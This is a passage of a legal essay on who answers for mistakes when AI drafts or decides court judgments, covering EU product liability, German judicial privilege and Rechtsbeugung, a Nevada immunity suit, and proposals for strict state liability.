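The company that sold the program seems the obvious party to hold liable, especially because Europe has just updated its product liability law. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the case is technically very complex,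 may presume the defect or the causal link.

The passenger still could not recover her €250 under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any such damage, does not trigger liability on its own. Nearly all the harm from a wrong civil judgment is pure economic loss. Even a man imprisoned because of a faulty program would need a doctor to diagnose psychological harm to claim compensation, because the directive doesn't list the loss of liberty.

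Ordinary German tort law helps him more than her. Under section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, someone who negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom or property is liable for the damage. The list includes freedom but not purely financial loss. The passenger also has no contract with the supplier. The court does have one, but it hasn't lost the €250.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped the passenger very little, though commentators sometimes blame the rest of the gap on the EU's failure to pass it. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a person's fault had caused the system's harmful output.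 It would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new ones, so the German judges' privilege would have survived. Its preamble also excluded cases in which an AI system only advises a human who then makes the decision, which is what happened with our signed draft.

### When a judge faces punishment

The crime that would lift the German privilege is usually *Rechtsbeugung*, perverting the course of justice as a judge. Under the BGH's formula (2013), the judge must consciously depart from the law in a serious way and follow her own standards instead. Carelessness isn't enough, but it can be enough if she thinks her decision may be indefensible and accepts that. According to a leading commentary quoted in *Rechtsbeugung (§ 339 StGB)* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2023), a paper by the German parliament's research service, people often report judges for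 this crime, but prosecutors very rarely bring charges and convictions are rarer still. In *Judging as Crime*, Stute (2022) looks at a century and a half of the offence and concludes that criminal penalties for judges have been largely ineffectual, partly because courts are bad at policing themselves.

The parliamentary paper describes a case that resembles a judge signing drafts without reading them. A local judge had to approve restraints for people in care homes, such as bed rails and straps. The law required him to see each person first. In 54 cases he did not, and filed prepared records of hearings that had never taken place, partly because he wanted more time for his family, his hobbies and his side jobs. In seven of these cases, the person was dead by the date of the supposed hearing. The Federal Court of Justice considered this *Rechtsbeugung* (perversion of justice).

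A judge who knowingly signs hundreds of machine-drafted judgments without opening the files, so that she can go home earlier, has a similar motive to the care-home judge. But the care-home judge broke a specific duty to hold a hearing and faked the records to hide it. It would be harder to prove that a judge who signs drafts knew she was departing from the law, and a judge who trusted the program too much hasn't committed the crime. She probably wouldn't be disciplined either, because a German judge's superiors may criticise her for delays but not for the content of her judgments, unless a mistake is obvious beyond doubt.

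When the program decides, there may be nobody who could have had the intent the offence requires. If a technician secretly changed a setting to help the airlines, prosecutors would have to show that he was acting like a judge, because the offence covers other officials only in that role. From December 2027, the supplier could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties under the AI Act. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to public bodies like courts.

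### A judge accused of leaving everything to AI

American judges have much broader personal immunity, and in August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered whether that immunity covers a judge who lets AI decide. T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a state judge, claiming that she had "relied wholly" on AI to rule in his case. He argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates her entire decision has no jurisdiction.

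Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, quotes the court's holding that immunity applies even to malicious acts, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. To decide whether an act is judicial, the court asks whether it is a normal function of a judge, took place in the judge's chambers, concerned a case before the judge, and arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case passes this test, so Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit. The test depends on the kind of act, regardless of how much thinking went into it.

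The ruling does not approve of delegating decisions to AI. Berman stresses that it contains no facts to support the claim that Parlade used AI. Eugene Volokh, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, points out that Phillips can still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint. The case was also a weak test of the question. Phillips represented himself, cited no authority for his jurisdiction argument, and may have to show why the court shouldn't treat him as a vexatious litigant, according to Yona in *No Can Sue*.

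A German claimant could also argue that a judge who did not judge has no claim to the judges' privilege. The argument would probably fail there too, because the privilege also protects the finality of the judgment, which doesn't depend on what the judge was thinking. The difference is that a German judge who acted maliciously could lose the protection, because that can be a crime. In Italy, Phillips would have a real case, at least against the state, if he could show that the delegation had produced a manifest error. The losing company in Oristano had trouble proving even the delegation, even though a chatbot's reply was printed in the judgment.

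### The passenger's position in each version

The table applies German law to the miscounted deadline. The last two columns are partly guesses, because Germany has no robot judge.

| | A judge signed the draft | The machine decided, with a human on request | The machine decided, with no human at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who corrects it? | Probably nobody, since her €250 is too little for an appeal | A human judge, if she objects in time | Nobody, unless the court reopens the case |
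| Who explains it? | The judge in her reasons; from December 2027 also the court, if the tool is high-risk | The program's written reasons; the court, under the GDPR | The same, though she can use the explanation only in a claim for damages |
| Who pays? | The state, but only for a crime or a manifest breach of EU law | Perhaps the state, if officials tested the program badly and she didn't neglect to object | Perhaps the state, if officials tested the program badly |
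| Who faces a sanction? | The judge, if she knowingly and seriously departed from the law | Nobody for the ruling; perhaps the supplier | Nobody for the ruling; perhaps the supplier |

Even in the last column, she could eventually reach a human judge. Article 34 bars the state from closing the ordinary courts to claims for damages against it. The first human judge to read her file might therefore be the one deciding whether the state owes her €250 for the program's mistake.

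### How much of the gap is new

Using AI changes who answers for a mistake much less than the debate suggests. If the judge had miscounted the days herself, without AI, the passenger still couldn't appeal, claim damages or have the judge punished. People who lose small cases because of a human mistake are already in the position that opponents of robot judges warn about when they say that nobody would answer for a machine's mistakes.

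Correction can work better for machine errors than for human ones when the machine errors are easy to see. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after the parties pointed out made-up quotes and other errors, and an appeal court in Georgia overturned a divorce order that relied on invented cases. Anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, but a wrong date in a €250 claim attracts less attention.

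One new problem is scale, because a program with this fault will dismiss every claim that passengers file between the third anniversary of the flight and the end of that year. Sanctions also lose most of their purpose. The threat of prosecution deters very few judges, but it marks a limit that a corrupt judge knows she is crossing, and a program can't know that. Even if the state fully compensates everyone who wrongly loses a case, that won't satisfy those who share Greco's view that the power to judge requires a responsible person.

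### Blame for a judge who couldn't check

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A judge who signs AI-written drafts could easily become one, because hers is the only name on the judgment, even though the ministry picks the program, the supplier keeps its workings secret, and her workload leaves nine minutes per file.

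Lawyers can easily make a judge responsible for a result she may be unable to assess. In a note on Mondaq, an Austrian law firm would let AI replace a judge in standardised proceedings as long as the judge "bears ultimate responsibility" and can overrule the machine. But the firm also asks how a judge can assess a result if she doesn't understand how the program reached it.

Judges can also blame people who work under them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that when Senator Chuck Grassley asked Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, about mistakes in a court document, Neals attributed them to a law student and banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting. The student may well have been at fault, but judges who are responsible for their rulings are also responsible for how their offices produce them.

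A fair rule would depend on what the judge could realistically have checked. The date of the flight is in the file, and a German judge knows when the three years start, so she deserves criticism for missing the mistake. But she could not have known that a search tool had hidden the one ruling in the passenger's favour. Italian law allows for this distinction because the state can recover money from a magistrate only for "inexcusable" negligence or intent. It is unclear whether Italian courts would excuse a judge who relied on a tool the ministry had authorised. If they didn't, careful judges would stop using such tools or redo all of the work, and the court would save no time.

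### Ways to close the gap

The most direct proposal is strict state liability, under which the state pays for a wrong machine decision without anyone having to prove fault. German law already has models for it. A person who is imprisoned and then acquitted on a retrial normally receives a fixed sum for each day in prison. In 1986, in a case from North Rhine-Westphalia, the Federal Court of Justice held the authorities liable for traffic lights that had shown green in two conflicting directions, although no official had made a mistake. A court program that miscounts days is a fairly similar case.

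For small claims, the compensation would cost little. If 400 of 10,000 claims were decided wrongly and no human corrected them, an average loss of €400 would leave the state owing €160,000. That is €16 per claim, compared with the €120 it charges to decide even the smallest one. A single wrong decision about a €250,000 contract would cost more than all 400 of these errors, which is a good reason for a cap on the amount.

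The larger cost is finding out which decisions were wrong. If every losing party can claim damages by saying that the program misjudged the storm, the claim becomes in effect an appeal, and the state has to pay human judges to hear it. Strict liability therefore suits mistakes that anyone can verify from the file, such as errors in dates, distances and sums, much better than disputed judgments about what counts as extraordinary. It would also create an odd inequality, because a passenger would get her money back if a machine had miscounted but not if a judge had. A legislature could remove this inequality by also compensating people for judges' arithmetic errors, though finance ministries may object.

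Another option is to make suppliers liable to the parties. Since 2002, a court-appointed expert in Germany has had to compensate a party for a judgment based on his false opinion, if he gave it intentionally or through gross negligence. A similar rule for software would make the people who can fix the fault liable. But the passenger would have to prove gross negligence inside a company she knows nothing about, and a supplier that may have to pay the losers of large cases will either charge the courts much more or not bid. It seems simpler for the state to pay the passenger and recover the money from the supplier, if their contract allows it.

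In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering the legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could themselves be liable for damage they cause. This would be a poor solution for courts. Frank Pasquale, writing for Jotwell, cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two colleagues that companies could use such robots as "liability shields". The program would have only the money someone had given it, and once that was gone, nobody else would have to pay.

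Courts could also reopen every claim that the program dismissed because of the same fault. That would be hard to justify to the airlines, which have relied on final judgments in their favour and whose only fault was to plead a bad defence. *Köbler* suggests an alternative, because it separates compensation from the judgment. The judgments could stand and the state could pay each passenger the money, including those who never knew they had lost because of a mistake.
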